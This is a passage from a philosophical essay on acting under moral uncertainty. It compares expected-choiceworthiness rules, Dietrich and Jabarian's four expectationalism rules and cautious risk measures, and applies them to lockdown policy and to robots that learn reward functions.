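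Zhao's argument doesn't extend to moral uncertainty, as Zhao acknowledges in a footnote. Whether one treatment works may be independent of whether another does, but the true moral theory is the same on every occasion. Suppose an agent has 50% credence in a moral hypothesis and makes a hundred choices that depend on it. Each time, one option is worth 1,000 if the hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false, while the other is worth 400 either way. If she always chooses the first, she has an even chance of ending up with 100,000 or nothing. Both formulas give that gamble a certainty equivalent of 25,000, which is less than the 40,000 she could have had for certain. The ratio between these amounts is the same for any number of choices, so repetition doesn't make the gamble more favorable.

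Some normative risk may still even out over a lifetime. Jane might be wrong about animals and right about lying, and if the two questions are largely independent, her errors will partly offset each other. But thousands of a person's choices depend on a few basic moral questions, so she has far less protection than Zhao's health agencies do. Someone could accept the whole argument about empirical risk and still have reason to be cautious about normative risk.

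### The spread that MEC leaves out

MEC includes no caution of either kind, beyond what the moral theories themselves contain. Kernohan (2021), in *Descriptive Uncertainty and Maximizing Expected Choice-Worthiness*, objects to this for factual uncertainty. When an agent doesn't know the facts, an option has a range of possible choiceworthiness values on each theory, and the range is wider when she knows less. MEC uses only the averages. Suppose every theory gives one option an even chance of having a choiceworthiness of 50 or −20, gives another a certain 10, and counts anything below 0 as impermissible. The averages are 15 and 10, so MEC favors the first option, although it has a 50% chance of being impermissible.

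Whether this is a defect depends on where the numbers come from. If each theory's score for an option already reflects the risk, lowering the score for risk would count it twice. If a theory is neutral about risk, as classical utilitarianism usually is, its supporters will deny that the spread matters. Kernohan's objection is strongest when the numbers measure only how good or bad each outcome would be and the theories don't determine how to combine them. Even then, a defender of MEC can use Zhao's argument to answer the objection in part, because purely factual risks tend to even out over many independent choices.

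Kernohan also notes that similar theories tend to give correlated results, and that correlation affects the spread of their weighted sum but not its average. Suppose an agent divides her credence equally between two theories that give an option the same average value, each with a standard deviation of 10. The weighted sum has a standard deviation of 10 if the theories' values are perfectly correlated, about 7.1 if they are uncorrelated, and zero if they are exactly opposed. But at most one of the theories is correct, and if one is, the option's actual choiceworthiness has a standard deviation of 10 in all three cases. The weighted sum can therefore make a risky option look safe.

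## Four ways to average over facts and values

Many moral choices involve uncertainty about both facts and values. If an agent wants to average over both, and the theories she takes seriously are cautious about risk, she has to decide whether their caution should apply only to her doubts about the facts, only to her doubts about values, to both or to neither. Dietrich and Jabarian give a rule for each option, and point out that earlier writers on MEC took one of the four for granted.

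### Options, valuations and value prospects

In Dietrich and Jabarian's model, a(x) is again the probability that option *a* leads to outcome *x*, and C(v) is the agent's credence in valuation *v*, one of a finite set that she takes seriously. A valuation assigns a number v(a) to every option, and v(x) is the number it assigns to getting outcome *x* for certain. They assume that these numbers are comparable across valuations in both unit and level. They admit this is a strong assumption and don't try to justify it.

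A risk-neutral valuation scores every option at the average value of its outcomes, Σ a(x) × v(x), while a risk-averse one scores risky options lower. Dietrich and Jabarian want to allow for both because the agent may not know which is correct. They think a theory of how to act on moral doubts should start from the doubts people actually have.

An option's value prospect lists the values it might turn out to have and the probability of each. The probability of a value *k* is

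p_a(k) = Σ a(x) × C(v), summed over every pair (x, v) for which v(x) = k

Jabarian's doctoral thesis, *Opérationnaliser l'incertitude morale* (2023), which develops this joint work, gives an example. A coin toss decides between two outcomes, which are worth 7 and 3 on one valuation and 3 and −1 on another. If the agent has equal credence in the two valuations, each of the four combinations of outcome and valuation has a probability of 1/4. The value prospect is therefore a 1/4 chance of 7, a 1/2 chance of 3 and a 1/4 chance of −1. It leaves out the fact that a value of 3 can come from either the worse outcome on the first valuation or the better outcome on the second.

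We can also remove one source of uncertainty. If we suppose that a particular valuation is correct, only the spread due to the facts is left. If we instead suppose that a particular outcome *x* will happen, only the spread due to values is left. We can call this second prospect p_x.

Two of the four rules require a valuation to assign scores to value prospects as well as options. For example, to score an even chance of 4 or 0, we find an option with an even chance of an outcome worth 4 or an outcome worth 0 on that valuation, and use the option's score. This works only if such an option always exists and all such options have the same score.

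Dietrich and Jabarian regard these as mild assumptions, but they exclude some theories. Under a theory that is more averse to risks to life than to equally large risks to art, two options can have the same value prospect but different scores. And since a prospect can contain any number, every valuation must also assign every possible value to some outcome, which excludes theories that only sort acts into permitted and forbidden ones.

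### The four rules

Each rule takes an average, but they differ in what they average.

| Rule | Score of option *a* | What it averages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Expectationalism | Σ C(v) × v(a) | the option's value on each valuation |
| Ex-Post Expectationalism | Σ a(x) × C(v) × v(x) | the value of each outcome on each valuation |
| Ex-Ante Expectationalism | Σ C(v) × v(p_a) | each valuation's score for the option's whole value prospect |
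| Reverse Expectationalism | Σ a(x) × C(v) × v(p_x) | each valuation's score for the value prospect of each outcome |

The four rules differ in what we imagine the agent learning before she applies a valuation. Under Standard Expectationalism, which is MEC, she learns which valuation is correct and uses it to score the option while its outcome is still uncertain. Under the Reverse rule, she learns the outcome but not the correct valuation. Under the Ex-Post rule she learns both, and under the Ex-Ante rule she learns neither. She then averages over everything she might have learned. This averaging is neutral about risk, so a valuation's caution can affect only the uncertainty that remains when she applies it.

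Oddly, the Ex-Ante rule uses a valuation to score a prospect that is uncertain partly because that valuation may be wrong. Dietrich and Jabarian intend this, because the rule is supposed to measure how attractive the agent's whole predicament is according to each valuation, before anything has been settled, and then average the results.

They compare the choice among these rules to a familiar problem for egalitarians. If two patients need the only available dose of a drug, tossing a coin gives them equal chances but unequal results. An egalitarian has to decide which kind of equality matters. Similarly, someone who wants to maximize expected value has to decide whether to assess options before or after the uncertainty is resolved.

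### Two gambles with the same odds

Jabarian's thesis includes a medical story that fits the numbers in the published paper. Ann, Bob and Claire have the same disease. Ann owns two grams of a medicine and needs both, while Bob and Claire need one gram each. Curing a person is worth 2. A health authority has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, on which only total well-being matters, and a deontological theory, on which violating someone's property rights also subtracts 4.

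If the authority leaves things as they are, Ann recovers, which is worth 2 on both theories. If it takes Ann's medicine and gives it to Bob and Claire, two people recover, which is worth 4 on the utilitarian theory and 4 − 4 = 0 on the deontological one. The authority can also let Ann keep her medicine and give Bob a new drug that is certain to cure him but has an even chance of causing a terrible side effect, which would subtract 4. On both theories, this option is worth 4 without the side effect and 0 with it.

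Both theories are risk-averse. On each, an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth 1, although its average is 2. Both formulas for caution in the previous section give a value of 1. With square-root utility, the gamble is worth (0.5 × √4)² = 1, and with r(p) = p² it is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1.

| | Utilitarian | Deontological | Standard | Ex-Post | Ex-Ante | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
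| Redistribute Ann's medicine | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Give Bob the new drug | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The Standard rule averages the two theories' scores, which gives (4 + 0)/2 = 2 for redistribution and (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for the new drug. The Ex-Post rule averages the possible final values, which are 4 and 0 for both options, so both score 2. Under the Ex-Ante rule, both options score 1, because they have the same value prospect, an even chance of 4 or 0, and each theory scores that prospect at 1. The Reverse rule gives redistribution a score of 1, because its only possible outcome has that same value prospect. It gives the new drug a score of 2, the average of 4 and 0, because the drug has two possible outcomes and the value of each is certain.

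MEC therefore allows the authority to redistribute the medicine but not to give Bob the new drug, although both options have the same even chance of being worth nothing. MEC is neutral only about normative risk, and its attitude to empirical risk comes from the theories. Even if the agent is certain that risk aversion is correct, MEC won't make her averse to the risk of being wrong about values. According to a Paris School of Economics summary of this research, people commonly think of MEC as neutral about risk in general.

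The choice of rule also matters in Susan's case, where MEC gave averages of 50 for treating Anne, 73.5 for splitting the vial and 50 for treating Charlotte. Suppose both of her moral hypotheses include caution of the form r(p) = p². Her options involve no empirical risk, so the Standard and Ex-Post scores stay the same. The Ex-Ante and Reverse scores are 50, 61.25 and 25, in the same order. Splitting the vial is still best under these rules, but treating Charlotte is much worse than treating Anne because it has a 50% chance of having no value.

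### The case for risk-impartiality

Dietrich and Jabarian call a rule risk-impartial if its attitude to risk comes from the agent's beliefs about which attitude is correct. When she is certain that the correct valuation is risk-averse, a risk-impartial rule is risk-averse too. Of the four rules, only the Ex-Ante rule is impartial about both kinds of risk.

Dietrich and Jabarian's support for the Ex-Ante rule has varied. Their 2018 working paper defends it conditionally, under the name "impartial value theory", arguing that it respects the agent's beliefs about risk and doesn't impose an attitude of its own. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich 2019) describes risk-impartiality as a natural default unless there is a convincing argument for another attitude. The published article explains the idea but defers its defense.

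The fullest defense, in Jabarian's thesis, relies on two principles. One is the value-prospect principle: an option's overall score should depend only on its value prospect. If outcomes include everything that might matter morally, and each valuation takes all of it into account, it is hard to see what could make one option better than another with the same chances of the same values. The Standard and Reverse rules violate this principle because each gives different scores to redistribution and the new drug, which have the same value prospect.

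An option's risk premium is the amount by which its score falls below its average final value. Under the unanimity principle, if every valuation the agent finds credible gives a value prospect the same premium, her overall score for an option with that prospect should include that premium. In the medical case, both theories give an even chance of 4 or 0 a premium of 1. The Ex-Post rule gives neither gamble a premium, so it violates the principle, and only the Ex-Ante rule remains.

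An alternative is to start from the theories' own scores, as MEC does, but reduce their average when the scores are spread out. Jabarian objects that scores alone contain too little information. With r(p) = p², the coin toss from the start of this section scores 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 4 on one valuation and −1 + 0.25 × 4 = 0 on the other. Redistribution also scores 4 and 0, so any rule that uses only these scores must treat the two options alike, although their value prospects are very different.

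The value-prospect principle is more contentious than it looks. Someone who thinks we should respond differently to moral and factual risks will deny that an option's value prospect contains everything relevant, because it doesn't show which kind of risk produces the spread in value. One possible reason to treat the risks differently is that factual risks even out over a lifetime more than moral ones do, so two options with the same value prospect today may belong to lifetimes with very different prospects.

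### Agents who are undecided about risk

The unanimity principle covers only agents who are certain about the correct attitude to risk, and few people are. The published article sets the others aside. Jabarian's answer follows from the Ex-Ante formula. Let M be the average of a value prospect p_a. The risk premium on a valuation is M − v(p_a), so the premium under the Ex-Ante rule is

M − Σ C(v) × v(p_a) = Σ C(v) × [M − v(p_a)]

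The Ex-Ante rule's premium is the average of the valuations' premiums, weighted by credence. Suppose the health authority has equal credence in a cautious theory, on which the new drug is worth 1, and a neutral theory, on which it is worth 2. The theories' premiums are 1 and 0, so the rule's premium is 0.5 and its score is 1.5.

The compromise treats uncertainty about the correct attitude to risk in a risk-neutral way. The two theories differ only in how they value a gamble between a cure and a side effect, not in how they value either outcome. That difference doesn't appear in the value prospect, which contains only the values of final outcomes, so the Ex-Ante rule handles it exactly as MEC does, by averaging 1 and 2. A very cautious agent might think she should lean towards the cautious theory when she is unsure how cautious to be. Jabarian doesn't go further because the cautious theory's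 score of 1 already includes a premium for all the risk in the prospect, so any extra reduction could count the same risk twice. He leaves open whether some other way of combining the scores could avoid this.

Averaging premiums can also lead to strange verdicts. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a benefit goes to the agent's daughter or to a stranger, and the agent has equal credence in two moral theories. On the first, which counts only her family and is neutral about risk, the outcomes are worth 10 and 0. On the second, which is impartial and cautious, with square-root utility, they are worth 5 each. The agent could instead choose an option that is certain to be worth 4.9 on both theories.

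The toss is better on each theory, since it is worth 5 on both. But its value prospect is a 1/4 chance of 10, a 1/2 chance of 5 and a 1/4 chance of 0. This prospect is worth 5 on the neutral theory and about 3.64 on the cautious one, so the Ex-Ante rule gives the toss about 4.32 and recommends the other option. The toss is risky only if the family theory is correct, and that theory is neutral about risk. The Ex-Ante rule still lowers the toss's score because it applies the impartial theory's caution to the family theory's values.

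### Whether theories should judge gambles between theories

A moral theory may specify how to weigh a chance of saving ten people against the certainty of saving four, but it is less clear why it should also determine how we weigh the chance that the theory itself is false. When the authority redistributes Ann's medicine, there is no risk on either theory taken by itself, yet the unanimity principle relies on the theories' scores for a hypothetical gamble with the same values.

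Whether this is reasonable depends on why the theories are cautious. On one view, the new drug is objectionable because it exposes Bob to a serious danger. Nobody faces a comparable danger if the authority redistributes the medicine, since everyone knows who will recover. Another reason for caution is that we don't know how much risk other people would accept on their own behalf. Reasons like these don't obviously apply to moral gambles. But if the theories are cautious because we should guard against the worst result, whatever it is, then the possibility that redistribution is worth nothing is as troubling as the possibility that the drug is worth nothing. The Ex-Ante rule is much more plausible for this kind of caution. However, its formula treats both kinds alike, because any two options with the same value prospect on a theory get the same score on that theory.

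Even if the theories share the same attitude to risk, the Ex-Ante rule can recommend an option that is worse on every theory. Take Jabarian's coin toss again and subtract 0.1 from the value of each outcome. With r(p) = p², it is worth 3.9 on one valuation and −0.1 on the other. Redistribution is worth 4 and 0, so it is better on both. But the value prospect of the coin toss is now a 1/4 chance of 6.9, a 1/2 chance of 2.9 and a 1/4 chance of −1.1. Its Ex-Ante score is

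−1.1 + (0.75)² × 4 + (0.25)² × 4 = 1.4

Redistribution scores only 1, so the rule favors the coin toss.

This could not happen if both theories had the same concave utility function. An option's whole value prospect is a mixture of its prospects on each theory, so under the independence axiom, an option that is better than another on every theory is also better overall. Buchak's formula violates independence, so an option can be better on every theory but worse overall. The daughter's case involved ordinary expected utility, and the ranking changed because the theories implied different attitudes to risk.

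A defender of the Ex-Ante rule could say that each theory's ranking of the options assumes that the theory is true, which the agent doesn't know. If we ask instead which value prospect is better, both theories favor the coin toss. This reply is coherent, but it conflicts with the most secure argument for taking moral uncertainty into account, which was that Jane should avoid the foie gras because it might be worse and couldn't be better. Under the Ex-Ante rule, an agent would sometimes have to choose an option that she is certain is worse, whichever theory is correct.

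The Ex-Post and Reverse rules have the same problem in a simpler form. Both score the new drug at 2, so they rank it above an option certain to be worth 1.5 on both theories, although the drug is worth only 1 on each. Of the four rules, only the Standard rule always preserves a ranking shared by all the theories. It does treat two gambles with the same odds differently, but that seems easier to accept than overriding a shared ranking, at least for people who think some reasons for caution apply only to factual risks.

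### When the rules agree

All four rules give an option the same score if the agent is certain that the correct valuation is neutral about risk to value. On a neutral valuation, a value prospect is worth its average. Each rule then takes the average given each thing the agent might learn, and averages those averages. The result is the overall average however we divide up the possibilities, just as a school's average mark is the average of its classes' marks, weighted by class size.

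Dietrich and Jabarian also prove a converse for a larger family of rules. The agent can imagine learning any kind of information before she applies a valuation, and each way of dividing up the worlds gives another rule. For example, she might learn the outcome only if a certain theory is true. The converse is that all these rules agree only if all her credence is in neutral valuations.

To see why, suppose that she has some credence in a valuation *w* that is not neutral. There must then be an option *a* for which w(a) differs from the average value of its outcomes on *w*. Take two rules that reveal the same information in every world where *w* is not correct. In the worlds where it is correct, one rule reveals only that, while the other also reveals the outcome. Their scores for *a* differ by

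C(w) × [w(a) − Σ a(x) × w(x)]

which cannot be zero. For the new drug, if *w* is the utilitarian theory, the difference is 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5.

The four main rules can agree by coincidence even when the agent is not certain that value is neutral. Suppose two equally credible valuations always agree on the values of outcomes, but one is risk-averse and the other is risk-loving by the same amount, so an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth 1 on the first and 3 on the second. All four rules then score this gamble at 2. But a rule that reveals the outcome only when the risk-loving valuation is correct scores it at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. So certainty about neutrality guarantees that the four rules agree, but it is necessary only for the whole family of rules to agree.

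Dietrich and Jabarian think hardly anyone can be completely certain that value is neutral in this sense. But if we follow Harsanyi and derive a theory's numbers from its ranking of gambles, any theory that satisfies the axioms of expected utility is neutral, and the choice among the four rules no longer matters.

Harsanyi used the same approach for a closely related problem. He imagined an observer who has to choose between societies without knowing which member she will be, or whose values she will have. He described her situation as one of "moral uncertainties". Under his axioms, she ranks options by the average of people's utilities, weighted by her chance of being each person. John Rawls, who used a similar thought experiment, argued that she should choose the option with the best worst case. If we replace people with valuations and the chances of being them with credences, their disagreement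 becomes one about how to act under normative uncertainty. Dietrich and Jabarian side with Sen against Harsanyi, and stress that Harsanyi's formula averages utilities, whereas MEC in their model averages values.

Suppose both theories in the medical case have square-root utility. Leaving things as they are has a utility of √2 ≈ 1.41 on both. Redistribution has a utility of √4 = 2 on the utilitarian theory and 0 on the deontological one, so it averages 1. The new drug has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 on both. An agent who averages utilities will therefore leave things as they are and count the two gambles as equally bad, as the Ex-Ante rule does with the original values.

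Whether MEC is neutral about normative risk thus depends on what its numbers measure. If they measure value independently, as when we count cures, MEC ignores the spread between theories. If they are utilities that already include the caution that the theories recommend, averaging them makes the agent cautious about moral gambles too, even if she never decided to be. To compare the theories, she would then need to know how their units of utility relate, and knowing that a cure is worth the same on both may not be enough.

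### What the rules require of comparisons

Unlike MEC, the Ex-Ante and Reverse rules generally need level comparability, because they combine values from different theories in a single prospect before applying a valuation's caution to it.

In the medical case, the deontological theory subtracted 4 for violating property rights. It could instead add 4 for respecting them. This raises every deontological score by 4 and, with r(p) = p², doesn't change how the theory ranks options and gambles. Leaving things as they are is now worth 2 on the utilitarian theory and 6 on the deontological one, and redistribution is worth 4 on both. The Standard rule still treats the two options as equally good, averaging 4 each. The Ex-Ante rule reverses its ranking. Leaving things as they are scored 2 and redistribution 1 before the change, but they now score 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 3 and 4.

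Redistribution has gone from a gamble to perfectly safe, and the only difference is whether we describe respect for property as a bonus or its violation as a penalty. A supporter of the Ex-Ante rule has to hold that one of these descriptions is correct. It is hard to find an exchange rate between utilitarian and deontological units, and it seems even harder to find out how good it is, in absolute terms, to leave someone's property alone.

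Philosophers who doubt that theories are comparable at all will have a more basic objection. In *Against Moral Hedging* (2015), Ittay Nissan-Rozen presents a counterexample to maximizing expected moral value and to a larger family of rules. He thinks these rules go wrong by falsely assuming that comparisons of moral value between theories are meaningful. A defender of MEC can reply, as MacAskill and Ord do, that the rule is only for cases where such comparisons are possible. In the medical case, however, both theories share a scale by stipulation and MEC still treats two gambles with the same odds differently, so the failure of comparisons can't explain that result. But if Nissan-Rozen is right about comparisons, switching to the Ex-Ante rule would make matters worse, because it requires more such comparisons than MEC does.

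## Risk measures applied to value hypotheses

Under the Ex-Ante rule, an agent's caution comes from the theories she finds credible. She could instead apply her own. To do this, she scores an option on each value hypothesis and then uses a risk measure, a rule that combines the scores and her credences in the hypotheses into one number, often giving extra weight to low scores. Financial analysts have long treated uncertain returns this way. We can suppose for now that the agent knows all the facts and is uncertain only about values.

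### Four measures on one table

Option A is excellent on two of her hypotheses and a grave wrong on the third. Option B is decent on all three.

| | Hypothesis 1 (credence 0.6) | Hypothesis 2 (credence 0.3) | Hypothesis 3 (credence 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 10 | −30 |
| Option B | 5 | 5 | 4 |

MEC favors A, which averages 6 against B's 4.9.

The simplest cautious measure is the worst case. The rule that uses it, which decision theorists call maximin, picks the option with the highest worst score. A's worst score is −30 and B's is 4, so the rule picks B.

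Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average score across the worst share of cases, and the agent chooses the share. If the agent chooses 20%, half of that share for A comes from hypothesis 3, on which A scores −30, and the other half from a hypothesis on which A scores 10, so A's CVaR is −10. B's CVaR is the average of 4 and 5, or 4.5. A share of 100% would give the plain average.

A third method is to put the scores through a concave function, average the results and convert back to a certainty equivalent. The square root won't work here because A has a negative score, but an exponential function will. The certainty equivalent is then

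−β × ln[Σ C(h) × e^(−v/β)]

where v is the option's score on hypothesis h, and a smaller β means more caution. With β = 10, A comes to −8.5 and B to 4.9.

Finally, the agent can use Buchak's risk weighting with credences in place of probabilities. With r(p) = p², A gets its worst score of −30 plus 0.9² times the possible improvement of 40, which is −30 + 32.4 = 2.4. B gets 4 + 0.9² × 1 = 4.81.

| Measure | Option A | Option B |
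|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 4.9 |
| Worst case | −30 | 4 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | −10 | 4.5 |
| Exponential, β = 10 | −8.5 | 4.9 |
| Risk weighting, p² | 2.4 | 4.81 |

Only the average favors A, but the other measures would too if they were set to be less cautious. CVaR favors A if the share is above 78%, risk weighting if the exponent is below about 1.3, and the exponential measure if β is above about 75. Moral errors even out less over a lifetime than factual ones do, which is a reason for some caution about them, but it doesn't determine which of these settings the agent should use.

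### What the measures need to know

Unlike the average, the cautious measures need level comparability, as the Ex-Ante rule did. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and applies the square root to their scores, but adding 5 to every score on the second theory would represent that theory equally well. Adding the 5 can change how she ranks her options, which it could not do if she used the average.

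| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average | Average of square roots | Theory 2, plus 5 | New average | New average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.12 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 1.79 |

B wins before the change and A wins after it, although the rankings and the sizes of the gaps under each theory stay the same. A leads by 0.8 in the plain average both times.

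Theory 1 favors A, and the gap between the square roots of its scores is 2 − 1.10 = 0.90. Theory 2 favors B, at first by a gap of 1.10, which outweighs theory 1. After the change, theory 2's gap is only √6.2 − √5 = 0.25, so A ranks higher. Under the square root, a loss on a theory with high scores matters less, as if high scores meant that things were already going well. The other measures also switch from B to A. The worst cases are 0 for A and 1.2 for B before the change, and 4 and 1.2 after it. Risk weighting with p² gives 1 for A and 1.2 for B before the change, and 4.25 and 2.45 after it.

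Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, studied how to combine the preferences of different types of people into one scale for judging a language model's answers. From their data, they could learn only how much better one answer is than another for each type of person. They proved that, under weak conditions, a formula that combines the types' scores for an answer will rank the answers the same way on every scale that fits such data only if it is a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant, which rules out maximin. If we replace types of people with moral theories, it follows that an agent who knows only differences in value within each theory, on a common unit, has to use some kind of average.

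An agent who wants to be more cautious than that needs a point at which the theories' absolute values match. Susan has one because, if neither of her patients survives, no welfare results, and that is worth zero on both of her hypotheses about chimpanzees. The health authority in Ann's case had no such point. Caution across hypotheses is therefore easiest to defend when they differ over how much something counts but agree on which outcomes contain nothing of value.

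### Measuring from a baseline

One way to avoid the problem is to score each option on each theory by how much better or worse it is than a baseline, such as doing nothing. If we add 5 to everything on theory 2, the option and the baseline rise together, so the difference stays the same. Using a baseline doesn't change how an average ranks the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule of Mark Colyvan's that weights the difference between two options in each state by the state's probability. With finitely many states, this rule always agrees with expected utility theory.

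With the cautious measures, the choice of baseline can determine which option wins. In the first table, if B is the baseline, B scores 0 on every hypothesis and A scores 5, 5 and −34. A's CVaR over the worst 20% is −14.5, so B wins. If A is the baseline, A scores 0 on every hypothesis and B scores −5, −5 and 34. B's CVaR is −5, so A wins. Under the worst-case rule, an option can beat the baseline only if it is better on every hypothesis.

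This may be reasonable if the baseline is doing nothing and people need a stronger justification for causing harm than for allowing it. But moral theories disagree about whether inaction has that status. A utilitarian who accepted the baseline to get a workable rule would be conceding a point to the deontologist before the comparison began.

A cautious agent can instead minimize her largest regret, where an option's regret on a hypothesis is how far it falls short of the best option available. In the two-theory example, A's regrets are 0 and 1.2 and B's are 2.8 and 0, so she chooses A wherever the theories place their zeros. Suppose she also has an option C, worth −10 on theory 1 and 5 on theory 2. C's largest regret is 14, so she won't choose it. But C is the best option on theory 2, which raises A's largest regret to 5 and B's to only 3.8, so she should now choose B. Lockhart's rule for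 equalizing the theories' ranges had the same defect, since a button that nobody would press could change what the trolley agent should do.

Both repairs also change what the agent is cautious about. Suppose that on one hypothesis both her options are catastrophic, scoring −1,000 and −1,001. A worst-case rule applied to absolute values would rank her options by that hypothesis alone, but the hypothesis hardly matters if we measure from a baseline. Ignoring a catastrophe she can't avoid seems sensible, but she is then averse to doing worse than some alternative, which is different from being averse to risk about value.

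### How one hypothesis can take control

Dietrich and Jabarian define maximin over all valuations with a credence above zero, so the size of a hypothesis's credence makes no difference as long as it isn't zero. In the first table, if we reduced the credence in hypothesis 3 from 0.1 to one in a million, A would still score −30 and lose. If we removed the hypothesis, A would win by 10 to 5.

This is awkward for a humble agent, who will hesitate to give any serious moral view a credence of exactly zero. The more views she admits, the more likely one of them is to change the ranking. Suppose she adds a fourth hypothesis on which A scores −30 and B scores −31. Maximin now ranks A one point above B, however small her credence in that hypothesis.

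The hypothesis with the lowest scores determines which option maximin favors, and its scores may be low only because of where its zero is set. If we subtract 100 from both scores on hypothesis 1, A's worst score is −90 and B's is −95. Maximin then favors A, because hypothesis 1, rather than hypothesis 3, now gives both options their worst scores.

CVaR limits this. With a share of 20%, a hypothesis can count for at most five times its credence. If the agent's credence in hypothesis 3 is 0.001, that hypothesis makes up at most 0.5% of the average, and the agent chooses A, which has a CVaR of 9.8. But a hypothesis with a credence of 20% or more can still fill the whole share and determine the choice by itself.

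### Acceptable public risk

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel asks whether a government should use rules like these when it imposes risks on its citizens. His example in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel 2025) is a decision about a lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic. For simplicity, he assumes that the government knows what each policy would lead to and is uncertain only about how to evaluate it. The government takes seriously a utilitarian view, a view that gives special weight to protecting the most vulnerable, and a libertarian view. The scores in the example are invented.

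| | Utilitarian (0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 | 10 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 | 5 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 | 0 |

MEC recommends a full lockdown and maximin recommends none. Van de Poel objects that maximin lets the libertarian view determine the choice, although the government has only 0.2 credence in it. He also doubts that the levels maximin compares are meaningful. This doubt matters because adding 10 to every libertarian score would change the worst cases to 10, 15 and 10, and maximin would then recommend a partial lockdown.

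The other measures favor different policies. CVaR over the worst 20% favors the same policy as maximin, because each policy's lowest score comes from a view with at least 20% credence. CVaR over the worst half gives scores of 10, 14 and 12, which favors the partial lockdown. Risk weighting with p² gives 16.2, 17.3 and 20.3, which favors the same policy as MEC. A government that resolved to be cautious about moral error could therefore defend any of the three policies by choosing a suitable measure.

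Van de Poel rejects MEC for public decisions of this kind, partly because he doubts that theories are comparable. His more original objection is that officials must be able to justify the risks they impose by giving their moral reasons and explaining why those reasons prevail. A government that used MEC could only point to the result of a calculation, which he thinks would sound technocratic. Maximin does better here because officials can name the result they were trying to avoid.

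This objection may prove too much. A government that doesn't know whether its hospitals will overflow also has to weigh how bad that would be by how likely it is, and nobody thinks this leaves it unable to explain its decision. It could defend the full lockdown by saying that protecting the vulnerable probably matters most and that the other policies would fail them badly. Van de Poel accepts that people can justify a decision by balancing reasons, but thinks that including credences in theories makes it unclear how the reasons themselves were weighed.

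Van de Poel would prefer officials to deliberate, treating moral uncertainty as one consideration among others from the start. This uncertainty may, for example, give them a reason to choose a policy they can later adjust. He also recommends Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection, in which people imagine looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes and ask whether it was acceptable. Van de Poel would have officials do this from the standpoint of several moral theories and try to avoid outcomes that are unacceptable under any credible theory. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) built an automated planner around Hansson's procedure and tried it on the question of whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

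The procedure doesn't require a common level, since each theory has its own line between acceptable and unacceptable. But a single credible theory is enough to rule out an option, much as under maximin. In van de Poel's illustration of another rule, each of the three lockdown policies is impermissible on at least one view. He allows that officials might then look for the least unacceptable outcome. That would require comparing how unacceptable the outcomes are on different theories, and he concedes that decision theory might help at that stage.

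### Caution across reward functions

Engineers have used these measures in machines that learn what people want. A robot's designers often represent its task as a reward function, which assigns a number to everything the robot might do or bring about. If the robot must infer the function from a person's instructions or behavior, many functions will fit the evidence, and it can assign a credence to each. Each function plays the part of a value hypothesis because it is a complete way of valuing the robot's options, although what the person wants is, strictly speaking, a fact about her.

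In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a simulated robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. The designer forgot that there might be lava, so the function doesn't settle how bad lava is. The robot samples reward functions that fit the evidence and plans for the worst of them, which usually keeps it out of the lava. To compare worst cases, the researchers first had to choose a reference point, the zero from which each sampled function measures reward. Shifting the zero never changed which plan had the best average, but it could change which had the best worst case. They tried setting the zero at the robot's starting position, at the average conditions of its training and at a measure of the total reward available, and the results differed substantially. The training average worked best, probably because the test resembled the training, and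 they expected the right choice to vary from case to case. A drawback of planning for the worst case is that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, looked for something between the worst case and the average. Their robot learns by watching demonstrations. It chooses the policy π, a rule for acting in each situation, that maximizes

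λ × E[ρ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[ρ(π, R)]

Here ρ(π, R) is the policy's average return if R is the correct reward function, and both E and CVaR are taken over the reward functions. The robot is neutral about what will happen but cautious about what is valuable. The formula is the same as MEC when λ = 1 and is pure CVaR when λ = 0. Of the two options in the first table, A scores higher only if λ is above about 0.93, with CVaR taken over the worst 20%.

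Their first test concerned a factory with aging machines. Replacing parts is expensive. Doing nothing costs less on average but carries a small risk of costing a great deal, and that risk increases as a machine ages. The robot considered 2,000 possible reward functions. With λ = 1 it never replaced anything, but with λ = 0 and CVaR over the worst 1%, it always replaced the parts of the oldest machines and sometimes those of younger ones. The intermediate policies gave up a little average return for a large improvement in the worst cases.

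In the second test, a demonstrator crossed a grid of white and red squares and stayed on the white ones, which left it unclear how bad red was. The robot that maximized average return took a shortcut through red. Brown and colleagues then tried two cautious versions that used the worst 5% of value hypotheses. The one that measured absolute return still crossed a red square, because white squares might carry a penalty too and a long detour uses many of them. The one that measured return relative to the demonstrator's avoided red completely. A penalty for white squares would lower the demonstrator's return too, so it largely cancels out, while a penalty for red would lower only the robot's. The two cautious robots had the same credences and degree of caution, and differed only in their baseline.

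Both cautious versions had better average and worst-case returns than earlier methods. But the researchers measured those returns with the same credences the robots had used for planning. So the results show that the rule works as designed, but not whether caution serves the demonstrator's actual wishes.

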